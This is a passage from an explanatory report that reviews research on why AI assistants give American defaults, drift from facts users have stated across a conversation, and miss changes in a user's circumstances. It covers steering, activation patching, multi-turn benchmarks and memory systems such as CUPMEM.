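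The figures support the first half of this explanation better than the second. Across the models, the increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American bias. Its correlation with the more even treatment of countries was only 0.47, which could be due to chance. Some of the rise in American bias may come from the scoring, since longer lists score higher even when they are fair. Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese don't have this problem because LocQA includes only one country for each, so a model has no other local answer to list.

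This comparison suggests that pretraining text isn't the only cause. A base model and its tuned version learned from the same pretraining text, so that text can't explain why one gives American answers more often than the other. It may still explain why a tuned model that has no other example defaults to the United States rather than, say, Kenya. Larger base models were also more biased than smaller ones, which suggests that some of the preference exists before tuning.

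An earlier paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), found something similar for opinions. It compared answers to international survey questions from people in seven countries with those from models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, before and after tuning. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians' answers more than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. The chat version's answers agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. Tuning also moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in China and Jordan, but made no significant difference relative to Germany or Australia.

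The same study tested how well models followed American, Indian and Nigerian speakers in a word-guessing game. The base models did about equally badly with all three groups. Training Mistral on example responses opened a gap between the groups, raising its accuracy by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians.

### Do the people rating answers cause it?

Raters could pass on their own assumptions, but the evidence for this is weak. In the guessing game, training on example responses had a much larger effect than preference training. Ryan and colleagues also examined Starling, a reward model, which is a separate model that scores replies during preference training. Starling had learned from rankings made by GPT-4, not people. They used it to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at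 0.93 with Americans' favourability ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll.

Yet the chat model trained with those scores didn't reproduce the ranking. Its treatment of countries stayed close to that of its base model. The researchers suggest that preference training has little effect on subjects that don't come up in it. In that case, a rater's ideas about tax deadlines would affect the model only if some of the training prompts covered a similar subject.

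Raters' nationality is also a poor guide to these defaults. In Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), Ryan notes that annotators are often from Southeast Asia. He suspects the annotation process is partly to blame, but leaves this for later work to explore.

### Defaults that survive rewording

Other research suggests that pretraining sets the most persistent defaults. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They counted an answer as a default if a model gave it in more than 65% of 30 attempts. Then they put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still gave the same answer.

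They followed one open model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training:

| Stage | All defaults | Defaults that survived rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| After training on example responses | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| After the final stage of training | 51.5% | 12.6% |

Tuning nearly tripled the number of defaults, but most of the new ones disappeared when the researchers reworded the question. The tuned model's default butterfly, the monarch, was already the base model's most common answer, and it remained the default after rewording. Its default random number, 42, changed when the question was reworded, and the base model had most often given a different number. The researchers found a tuning example in which an assistant suggests 42 when asked for a random number, but they could rarely trace a default to a single example.

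This result differs from LocQA, where tuned models gave more answers instead of settling on one, because Vo and colleagues asked for a single choice while LocQA let models list any number of answers. Vo and colleagues did not test national rules, so it's unclear how much of the American default would remain if the questions were reworded.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a more decisive method, swapping the tuning datasets between different base models. They looked at cognitive biases of the kind psychologists study in people. If tuning caused a bias, it should have moved with the dataset, but it mostly stayed with the base model. The same swap with LocQA's questions would show whether the rise in American answers comes from particular tuning datasets or from instruction tuning in general.

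### Knowing the answer and not giving it

Missing knowledge is the easiest cause to test because researchers can name the country in the question. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions in the form "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models. Among models that got more than 70% right, accuracy and the American share of errors correlated at 0.64.

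The share of errors that give the American answer can grow while their number falls. If one model makes 40 mistakes and 10% are American, that is four American mistakes. If a better model makes 10 and 30% are American, that is three. The researchers argue that the pattern rules out random guessing when a model lacks the facts. However, a model that lacks the answer for a country may well default to the American one, so these errors could still reflect gaps in knowledge.

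Asking the same questions with and without naming the country provides clearer evidence. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan.

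The explicit–implicit localization gap compares a model's scores on questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. For Turkey, it is the model's score when the question is in English and begins with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", minus its score when the question is in Turkish and doesn't name the country. Across seven models, the gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 35 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

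The gap shrank greatly when the researchers put one local word, such as "baguette" or "Istanbul", before the question, even without a full statement of where the user lives.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. These are the percentages of local answers from the smaller Gemma 2 model, where guessing would give 50%. The middle column shows the effect of steering, a way of altering the model's internal activity:

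| Type of question | Country not named | Not named, with steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city the user probably lives in | 43 | 80 | 100 |
| Which name the user probably has | 61 | 74 | 91 |
| Local food, traditions and laws | 56 | 61 | 79 |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75 | 77 | 86 |

The city questions exaggerate the problem. "I live in Turkey" almost answers whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul, and without it the model can only guess. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of those questions when it wasn't told the country, which was reasonable but counted against it. The last two rows, where the gaps were 23 and 11 points, are more relevant to tax and benefits.

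Even the smaller gaps show that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use. The sentence "I live in Turkey" contains no information about what people there usually drink, so a model that answers correctly only after reading it must already have learned the fact. It lacked a reason to choose that answer, and training it on more text about Turkish drinks wouldn't necessarily help. Similarly, an assistant that gives the Irish deadline as soon as someone writes "in Ireland" already knew the date.

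### Finding the country inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the point at which the smaller Gemma 2 model takes the country into account. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates the model's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers copy that activity from one run into another and see how the answer changes.

In one version, the source run had a question that began with "I live in" and the name of the country, with answers labelled A and B. The other run had the same question without the country, and its answers were labelled 1 and 2. The labels are what make the test informative:

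- After copying from an early layer, the model still gave its original answer, so the copied activity had made no difference.
- After copying from a late layer, it replied with a letter, so it had simply taken over the finished answer from the source run.
- After copying from the layers between, roughly 23 to 30, it often gave the number of the local answer. The copied activity had therefore carried the country across, and the model had worked out the answer from its own list.

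The researchers repeated this with a source question that was in the local language and didn't name the country. The effect appeared in the same layers but was weaker. The language of a question and an explicit mention of the country therefore seem to influence the answer through similar parts of the model.

They used this finding to steer the model without changing the prompt. They averaged its internal activity over questions that named a country and subtracted the average over the same questions without the country. The result is a steering vector, *v*, which they added to the model's activity, *h*, as it wrote each new word:

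new *h* = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. Steering produced more local answers on every type of question, as the table shows, but never as many as naming the country. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each country, so the results may overstate how well steering works. A vector made only from questions about names also worked on food and customs, so it seems to represent the country more generally. An average of the vectors for other countries also helped somewhat. It still improved the answers when there were five countries to choose from, so it wasn't merely pushing the model away from the United States.

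However, steering can be imprecise. When the model was steered towards Turkey and asked to describe a traditional dance, it chose the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Steered towards Bangladesh, it chose a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. Choosing a neighbouring country's dance may be a small mistake, but if steering towards Ireland produced British tax rules, Aoife would still get the wrong deadline.

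Later work has looked for better ways to steer models. *YaPO* (2026) found that simple averaged vectors may be good enough for short answers but can widen the gap in longer ones, and that vectors trained on preferred answers did better. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, examined how methods that help a model share knowledge between languages can also make its answers less local. In the deeper layers of the models they studied, the direction that helped share knowledge from English was almost independent of the direction that made answers local, so developers might be able to adjust one without much effect on the other.

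### Naming the country makes stories more alike

Stating the country has a drawback in creative writing, because the replies become less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 open-ended requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 replies to each. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, naming a country in the prompt raised the average similarity between replies from 0.34 to 0.37 for the smaller Gemma 2 model and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. The increase for GPT-4o is little more than the margin of error.

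The replies also became more stereotyped, according to pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o. In Turkish, it rated Gemma's replies as the more stereotyped in 22% of comparisons when the prompt named the country, and in less than 1% when it didn't. Yet it also rated the replies that named the country as more faithful to the culture. Steering reduced stereotypes in every language except French. No one from these cultures rated the replies, so the results depend on GPT-4o's ratings alone.

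This is a good reason not to mention Ireland in every prompt for a bedtime story. It matters much less for a tax return, where everyone in the same position should get the same date.

### Teaching a model where its facts apply

Pretraining could explain why a model has learned facts about several countries but not when to use each, even if the training data includes enough local text. Developers often remove a page's web address, which may be the best clue to where its claims apply. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on the same news articles. Some models were trained on the text along with each article's web address, country and continent, and others on the text alone. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the models had to come from these labels.

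The researchers then asked 1,700 questions that have different answers in different countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question with the name of one country and then another, and counted a success if the model's preferences shifted towards the right answer both times. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels succeeded on 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

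The labels helped, but size made a much bigger difference. In a separate test of how well models predicted news articles, the web address alone provided nearly all the benefit, perhaps because it often contains a country code such as ".ie". Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once and used only news, so the effect could differ in the far larger models behind commercial assistants.

They also trained models with one continent's articles left out. Those models were worse at predicting news from the missing continent, with or without labels. A label can help a model connect the Irish deadline with Ireland, but only if the deadline appeared in its training text.

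## Why do answers slide away from facts the user has stated?

Answers can drift from a fact the user has stated when the model fails to connect that fact with a new question, even though the earlier message is still in its context window. Experiments also suggest that models build on their own early guesses, and that tendencies learned in training pull answers back towards a default. Most of this evidence comes from coding, maths and database tasks, so it only indirectly shows how models treat a fact such as Aoife's country.

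### One request in several pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares how models handle a complete request and the same request in pieces. In one of its maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes to melting, and needs 60. The model either gets all of this at once or first gets only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then one more detail per message. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours, but a model that loses track of the melting would answer three.

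The researchers split 600 requests this way. The tasks were writing Python code, querying databases, choosing software commands, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in most tasks. Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each request ten times in each form.

Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by an average of 39%. The models kept about 95% of their original scores when all the pieces came as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

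A score can fall because a model can no longer solve some requests, or because it solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues measured aptitude, which is a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability, which is the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Suppose models A and B each attempt ten requests ten times and succeed in 60 of the 100 runs:

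- Model A solves six requests every time and never solves the other four. Its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0.
- Model B solves nine requests in six or seven runs out of ten, and never solves the last one. Its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is also 90.

Splitting the requests made the real models more like model B. Their aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while their unreliability rose by 112%. If the same is true of tax questions, Aoife could get 31 October in one run of her chat and 15 April in another, even if she sent the same messages.

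Making the models' output less random did not solve the problem. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points for complete requests and 30 for split ones. The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others.

Newer models do somewhat better, though the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onwards and found a drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The 33% is relative to sending the same pieces in a single message, while the original 39% was relative to the complete request. Measured the article's way, the original drop would have been about 36%.

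In the experiment, each new detail changed the whole answer, as the melting does in Jay's problem, so these percentages don't estimate how often an assistant would forget where Aoife lives. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no such drop when they translated a document two sentences at a time, because they could translate each part without the rest. Aoife's chat falls between these cases because her questions are fairly separate, but the right answer to the last one depends on a fact from her first message.

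### Building on an early guess

Laban and colleagues think models often answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep those assumptions when the user supplies the real details. On the coding and maths tasks, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers recorded when models answered but did not control it, so other differences between the conversations, such as problem difficulty, could explain some of this gap.

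The length of the answers also fits this explanation, since models that patch an old answer instead of starting again would probably write longer ones. On several tasks, answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the complete request. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.

Aoife said in her first message that she lives in Dublin, so the assistant didn't have to guess her country, but one of its replies could still introduce an American assumption. Suppose its third reply advised her to save for "quarterly estimated taxes", which is an American arrangement. The model would then read that advice alongside her statement about Dublin every time it replied. Laban and colleagues did not test facts of this kind, but their results suggest that later answers might build on the advice.

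### Misreading the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that the real trouble is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. For example, a user who adds a detail without objecting to the last answer may be trying to correct it, while the model takes the message as approval. Their formula has the same form as the one Miao and colleagues used for country:

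P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | request) × P(request | conversation)

Here the user's request takes the place of the country. Liu and colleagues argue that models remain good at carrying out a request they have understood, but that conversation makes the request harder to understand.

They tested this with four of the same tasks, after putting the pieces into a more natural order. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 91% on complete requests to 49% on split ones, so the problem isn't confined to older models. They then tried three remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 87% on complete requests and 54% on split ones. Adding a summary of the conversation raised the score on split requests to 55%, and a memory system that retrieved facts about the user raised it to 57%. When a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 74%.

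The small benefit from the memory system suggests that forgetting is not the main problem. The facts were already in the conversation, and retrieving them again gave the model no guidance on how to apply them. An assistant could have a note that Aoife lives in Dublin and still not treat it as relevant to her deadline.

The success of rewriting is weaker evidence about which explanation is right. The second model followed rules that another model had derived by comparing failed conversations with complete requests. One published rule is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. Following it also removes the assistant's early guesses, so Laban and colleagues' explanation would also predict the improvement. Liu and colleagues further argue that users leave out information a model would need and that larger models can't overcome this, but the simulated user in these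 tests had supplied everything by the end of each conversation.

### A new task that depends on an old fact

Aoife's chat moves from invoices to software to tax, while her country stays the same. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested conversations with similar changes of task. They took problems with known answers and wrote earlier turns that led up to each one. In some conversations, the user only added details. In others, the user finished one task and began a related one that shared some details, such as finding a restaurant in New York and then asking to book a table there. They also tested conversations in which the user changed a detail, but failures in those conversations involve stale facts, not drift.

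These are GPT-5.5's scores, as percentages, when the user added details or changed task twice:

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| User adds details | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| User changes task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |

Changing the task hurt performance much more than adding details did on maths and database queries, but less on web research. Each figure is based on 50 to 200 problems, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

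To find out where the failures began, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details, but only 82% when the user had changed task twice. Some wrong answers therefore probably began with a misunderstanding of the request, as Liu and colleagues would expect. Four models also did worse when the user made further changes after switching tasks than when the switch came last.

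The results for added details are hard to reconcile with the earlier studies. In Tack's test, GPT-5.5 lost only three points on maths, whereas in Liu and colleagues' test GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6% on problems from the same collection. Tack's team spread the details over only three turns, while Liu's team split each request into as many pieces as possible. The number of pieces may explain part of the difference, though Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o became unreliable even when a request was split into two pieces.

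### Facts in the middle of a conversation

A model may also give some parts of a long text less weight than others. Laban and colleagues checked this in the summary task. The user supplied new documents over eight turns, and the model updated a summary with citations each time. In the last summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third. Models also cited documents from the first turn more than those from the middle turns. The imbalance was generally smaller in stronger models.

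By this pattern, a fact in Aoife's opening message would be safer than one in her third, so position doesn't explain her case well. The summary task also involved tens of thousands of words or word fragments, far more than ten turns about invoices. And the researchers counted citations, which show which documents a model used but not how it weighed them internally.

### The pull of a trained default

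A fact the user states may compete with a habit the model learned in training. The clearest comparison is with replies that slip into English. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer questions in Chinese, Arabic, Russian or English using documents supplied with the question. The instructions specified the reply language, and the examples were in that language. In one test in Chinese, the share of replies in the right language fell from 92% to 68% when the documents were in English instead of Chinese.

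When the models strayed from the requested language, they mostly switched to English, even if neither the question nor the documents were in English, so they weren't simply copying the language of the documents. The switch often came partway through step-by-step reasoning that had begun in the requested language.

Many of these answers were correct apart from the language. With English documents, Llama's answers to Chinese questions scored 0.18 for overlap with the reference answers, and 0.26 after the researchers translated the replies that were in the wrong language into Chinese. The models had often interpreted the question correctly and then switched languages while writing the answer. An assistant that can give the Irish deadline and has "Dublin" in its context could fail in a similar way if American wording is the more familiar continuation.

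This comparison has limits. More than half of the inconsistencies were differences in how a name was written, which matter less than a wholly English reply. Li, Xu and Xie attribute the slide to the dominance of English in pretraining text, but they didn't test this by changing that text. Each slip also happened within one reply, so the study can't show that a stated preference weakens over several turns.

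Replying in the right language doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as customer-service agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. Average success was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language, but it fell to 51% when the company's rules, records and tool descriptions were also in that language. Across 168 sets of tests, the correlation between how often the agent used the expected language and how consistently it repeated its successes was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Language drift therefore doesn't explain most of the variation in performance. The agents' most common mistakes were leaving out a required step, breaking a company rule and misreading the request.

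Of these explanations, only the trained default has support from tests of situational facts. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models sometimes gave American answers even when the question named another country, and Miao and colleagues found that models could recognise a user's country without using its units. These tests did not include a long, changing conversation between the fact and the question. The evidence on early guesses, misread requests and neglected middle turns comes from longer conversations, but on tasks such as maths and coding. A study could test all of these explanations together by stating a country at the start, varying the number and content of the turns that follow, and then asking about a deadline.

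### Does correcting the assistant help?

If Aoife notices the mistake, she can write, "No, I'm in Ireland." *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar, though no study here tests exactly this kind of correction. Simulated users interrupted a voice assistant's spoken reply to add or change a requirement, such as a diet or a budget. The assistant had to take in the new information without losing what the user had said before.

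The researchers sorted most failures into three types:

- Contextual inertia: the assistant acknowledges the interruption but doesn't apply it properly. One promises to avoid caffeine, then recommends a drink that contains it.
- Interruption amnesia: the assistant drops an earlier requirement that still holds. One gives times in two time zones after the first interruption but not after the second.
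- Objective displacement: the assistant deals with the interruption and abandons the original request.

Interruption amnesia is the type of failure closest to drift, and it accounted for 202 of the 527 failures across the four models. Contextual inertia accounted for another 182. In Aoife's chat, a model with contextual inertia would apologise for overlooking Ireland and then give another American rule. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the model has corrected its mistake.

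Grok Voice Agent did best, handling 48.5% of the 200 conversations without an error, and Gemini Live did worst, at 16.5%. These figures probably understate how well the assistants would do in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which an automatic check had already flagged a failure by one of the models. In a sample of 48 conversations, the four models failed 92 times when the user interrupted and 55 times, or 40% fewer, when the user waited for the reply to end. Someone typing to a chatbot normally waits, so typed corrections may work better.

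A second model could check the conversation for problems and prompt the assistant to recover from them. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, ReIn, on customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The second model looks for requests that are ambiguous or that the service can't fulfil. If it finds one, it adds a recovery plan to the agent's reasoning before the agent replies. The plan is either to file an internal report about the ambiguity or to pass the customer to a human.

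ReIn improved the success of both agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) with every monitoring model the researchers tried. It also worked better than adding recovery instructions to the system prompt. Without ReIn, agents had almost no success with ambiguous requests, but that baseline is misleading because success required filing the internal report, a step the researchers had introduced for the study.

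The errors in this test came from users, and nobody corrected the agent. ReIn might help with drift if the monitoring model also compared each draft answer with the facts the user had stated, but Kim and colleagues did not try this.

### Repeating the facts, or keeping a record of them

The simplest remedy is to repeat the relevant facts. Laban and colleagues tried this on the coding, database, software-command and maths tasks, with these average scores:

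| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with earlier details repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with all the details repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition helped, but neither model regained its original score. Even when the final message contained every detail, the model's earlier attempts were still in its context. Repeating everything at the end is also impractical to automate, since a company can't know which message will be a user's last.

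Tack and colleagues found a similar limit with GPT-5.5. When the user changed task during the database conversations, restating the current request and all the relevant details at every turn raised the model's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole problem in one message. Because the researchers supplied the correct request themselves, the remaining gap can't come from losing track of it, and the model must sometimes have failed to act on the request it was given.

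Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the assistant to gather everything they have told it, then take that text to a new chat. The new chat starts without the assistant's earlier guesses, unless the assistant copied them into its summary. Only one fact matters in Aoife's case, so she can simply ask, "When is my Irish tax return due?" But she would have to repeat something she had good reason to think was settled, and suspect a problem before she had seen one.

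A system can instead keep the facts in a separate record. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) does this for agents that handle tasks such as travel bookings and returns. Ordinary software fills in one part of the record with facts from tools, such as a flight's price and fare class, and the source of each fact. The other part lists the user's goals, the details still missing and the conditions that any action must satisfy. The model updates this list in a hidden note before each reply, and the system feeds the note back at the next turn.

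The software then checks new facts against the conditions. If a customer wants to change a flight and the fare class doesn't allow it, the software blocks the change, records why, and can then cancel and rebook. The customer's original requirements stay in the record throughout.

The gains were consistent but modest. With the record, GPT-5.5's average success rate on the shop tasks rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, and the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts rose from 46% to 51%. On tasks that combined several services, such as deliveries and travel, its score rose from 22.5 to 29.8 out of 100. The best competing method, which condenses the conversation around the user's goals, reached 79% on the shop tasks, half the record's gain. GPT-4.1 played the customers, and real customers may state their requirements less clearly.

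For Aoife, such a record could attach "lives in Ireland" to every question about tax. The record would help only if the model wrote that condition down, since no software extracts it from her messages. The automatic check also compares conditions only with facts that come from tools, so it could catch the conflict if the model looked up the deadline and found an American page, but not if the model recalled 15 April from training.

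## Can assistants tell when a user's situation has changed?

When a user's situation changes, a fact about them stops being true, unlike in cases of drift, and the assistant has to stop relying on it. In the main study of this problem, from 2026, the best model could usually recognise that a fact about a user was out of date when asked directly. It was much less reliable at taking the change into account in other answers, and most models went along with questions based on the old fact.

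### Why people rarely announce a change

Suppose Aoife moves from Dublin to Lisbon. She is more likely to ask her assistant for help with something the move has made necessary, such as an email to a Portuguese electricity company, than to tell it that its note about Dublin is out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *STALE* that people talk to an assistant at scattered moments, often because they need something, and that each message reveals only part of their circumstances. In one of their examples, a user who has described Seattle as home later talks about getting the electricity and water connected at a new flat in Portland, but never says that they have left Seattle.

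The user has little reason to state the missing step, because a human listener would probably fill it in, a process Lewis called accommodation. The user may also have forgotten mentioning Seattle months earlier.

Chao and colleagues treat a user's situation as a set of hidden attributes, such as home city, health and way of getting to work. At time *t*, the situation is

S(t) = the value v(a, t) of every attribute *a*

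The assistant never sees these values. It sees messages, each of which supports a belief about one or more of them. An "implicit conflict" arises when two conditions hold:

1. a new message, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, rules out a belief that an earlier message supported;
2. no message since the earlier one has said outright that the belief is out of date.

In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as with Seattle and Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a bicycle is no longer a sensible way to commute. Aoife's move produces a direct conflict about her address and a propagated one about her tax deadline.

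Sometimes the evidence for a change is weak. For example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot and blames the dry heat. They have probably moved to a desert, but they could be on a long visit. Similarly, a user who is setting up utilities might be doing so for a second home rather than moving.

### Three tests of the same change

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each kind. Language models wrote the old and new statements, and members of the research team reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed each statement in its own chat and put the two chats among 48 others on unrelated subjects, for a history of about 150,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Three questions about each scenario give 1,200 in all. For the cyclist with the broken leg, they are:

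- Recognising the change: does the user still cycle to work? The model should realise that this may no longer be true.
- Resisting a false premise: since the user cycles every day, can the model draw up a maintenance plan for the bike? It should challenge the assumption or mention the injury.
- Acting on the change unprompted: can the model suggest a commute plan for this week? It should avoid cycling without any reminder of the injury.

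The researchers asked each question separately so that answering one could not help with another. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. The last two rows are for GPT-4o-mini with an added memory system, either LightMem, which already existed, or CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built.

| Model | Direct: recognise | Direct: resist premise | Direct: act unprompted | Propagated: recognise | Propagated: resist premise | Propagated: act unprompted | Overall |
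|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, did best of the nine models tested without a memory system. On direct conflicts, it recognised 92% of the changes but resisted only 30% of the false premises. None of the other eight resisted more than 5% of the false premises on either direct or propagated conflicts. Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system because the models had to work out a consequence that nobody had mentioned.

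The false-premise questions are the least natural of the three. They refer to "the user" in the third person, and the instructions were to write a question that someone who had missed the news might ask. Aoife knows she has moved, so she wouldn't ask for a cycling route to her old office in Dublin. But she might ask when her Irish tax return is due without realising that the move could affect where she pays tax. People are most likely to ask an assistant a question with a false premise when they don't know the consequences of a change, and an assistant that accepts the premise can't help them notice the mistake.

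Each scenario contains only one change, while real circumstances often change gradually or several at a time. The unrelated chats came from another dataset, so the histories don't read like one person's life. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. It agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 240 and was usually too strict when it disagreed. On the unprompted questions, it rejected about 17% of the answers that people accepted, so the models may have done slightly better than the table shows. It was also instructed to mark vague replies to these questions as failures, which could penalise a cautious assistant.

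### Finding the new fact without using it

A system may answer wrongly because it never found the new information. Chao and colleagues checked for this in LightMem, which saves notes from chats and retrieves up to 20 for each question. The retrieved notes included the new evidence for 77.5% of the recognition and false-premise questions and 67.8% of the unprompted ones. Even with that evidence available, GPT-4o-mini failed 56% of the recognition questions, 99% of the false-premise questions and 79% of the unprompted ones.

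Part of the problem arose when LightMem saved new information. It compared each new note with the three most similar old ones, which included the outdated fact in 60.5% of cases. But it flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for updating, so the old facts stayed in memory alongside the new ones.

One user in the benchmark moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the system correctly answered that they had moved. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and gave advice about Seattle. Ranking doesn't explain every failure, because most answers to the unprompted questions were wrong even though the old evidence came first only about a quarter of the time.

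Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, found a similar problem when they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash every fact it needed, so that nothing depended on retrieval. It got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators attributed errors to this cause less often, so 16 is probably an upper limit. The model's 270 correct answers suggest that current models usually cope when they have the relevant evidence and the changes are fairly explicit.

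Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of a text while processing another. They divided the attention from the question to the new chat by the attention from the question to the old one. This ratio tended to be higher when the model answered correctly, especially in the middle layers. Little attention ran from the new chat back to the old one, so there was no clear sign that the models had reconciled the two before reading the question.

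This analysis doesn't show that attention caused the right answers. It used at most 20 examples per group and left out the false-premise questions because the models got too few of them right. Attention also doesn't fully determine what a model writes. A stronger test would change the model's internal activity and check whether the answer changed, as Veselovsky and colleagues did with country.

### Updating old facts when new ones arrive

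CUPMEM tries to settle such conflicts before anyone asks a question. It works in four steps:

1. After each chat, it extracts statements about the user's current situation and files them under one of ten areas, such as health, location or transport.
2. It searches for older facts that the new ones might affect, including facts in other areas. A broken leg, for example, leads it to check how the user commutes.
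3. A language model decides whether to keep each older fact, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system answers from the facts that are still current and treats outdated ones as history.

The "unknown" label is useful because a change can rule out an old fact without revealing the new one. The broken leg makes cycling unlikely, but doesn't show whether the user now takes the bus or works from home.

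CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on false premises. It scored much lower on unprompted action, with 32% for direct conflicts and 43% for propagated ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% without any memory system. So CUPMEM could mark Aoife's Dublin address as outdated and still fail to apply the change when she asked an ordinary question about tax. It can also track only facts that fit its fixed list of areas. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

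### Checking an answer for outdated assumptions

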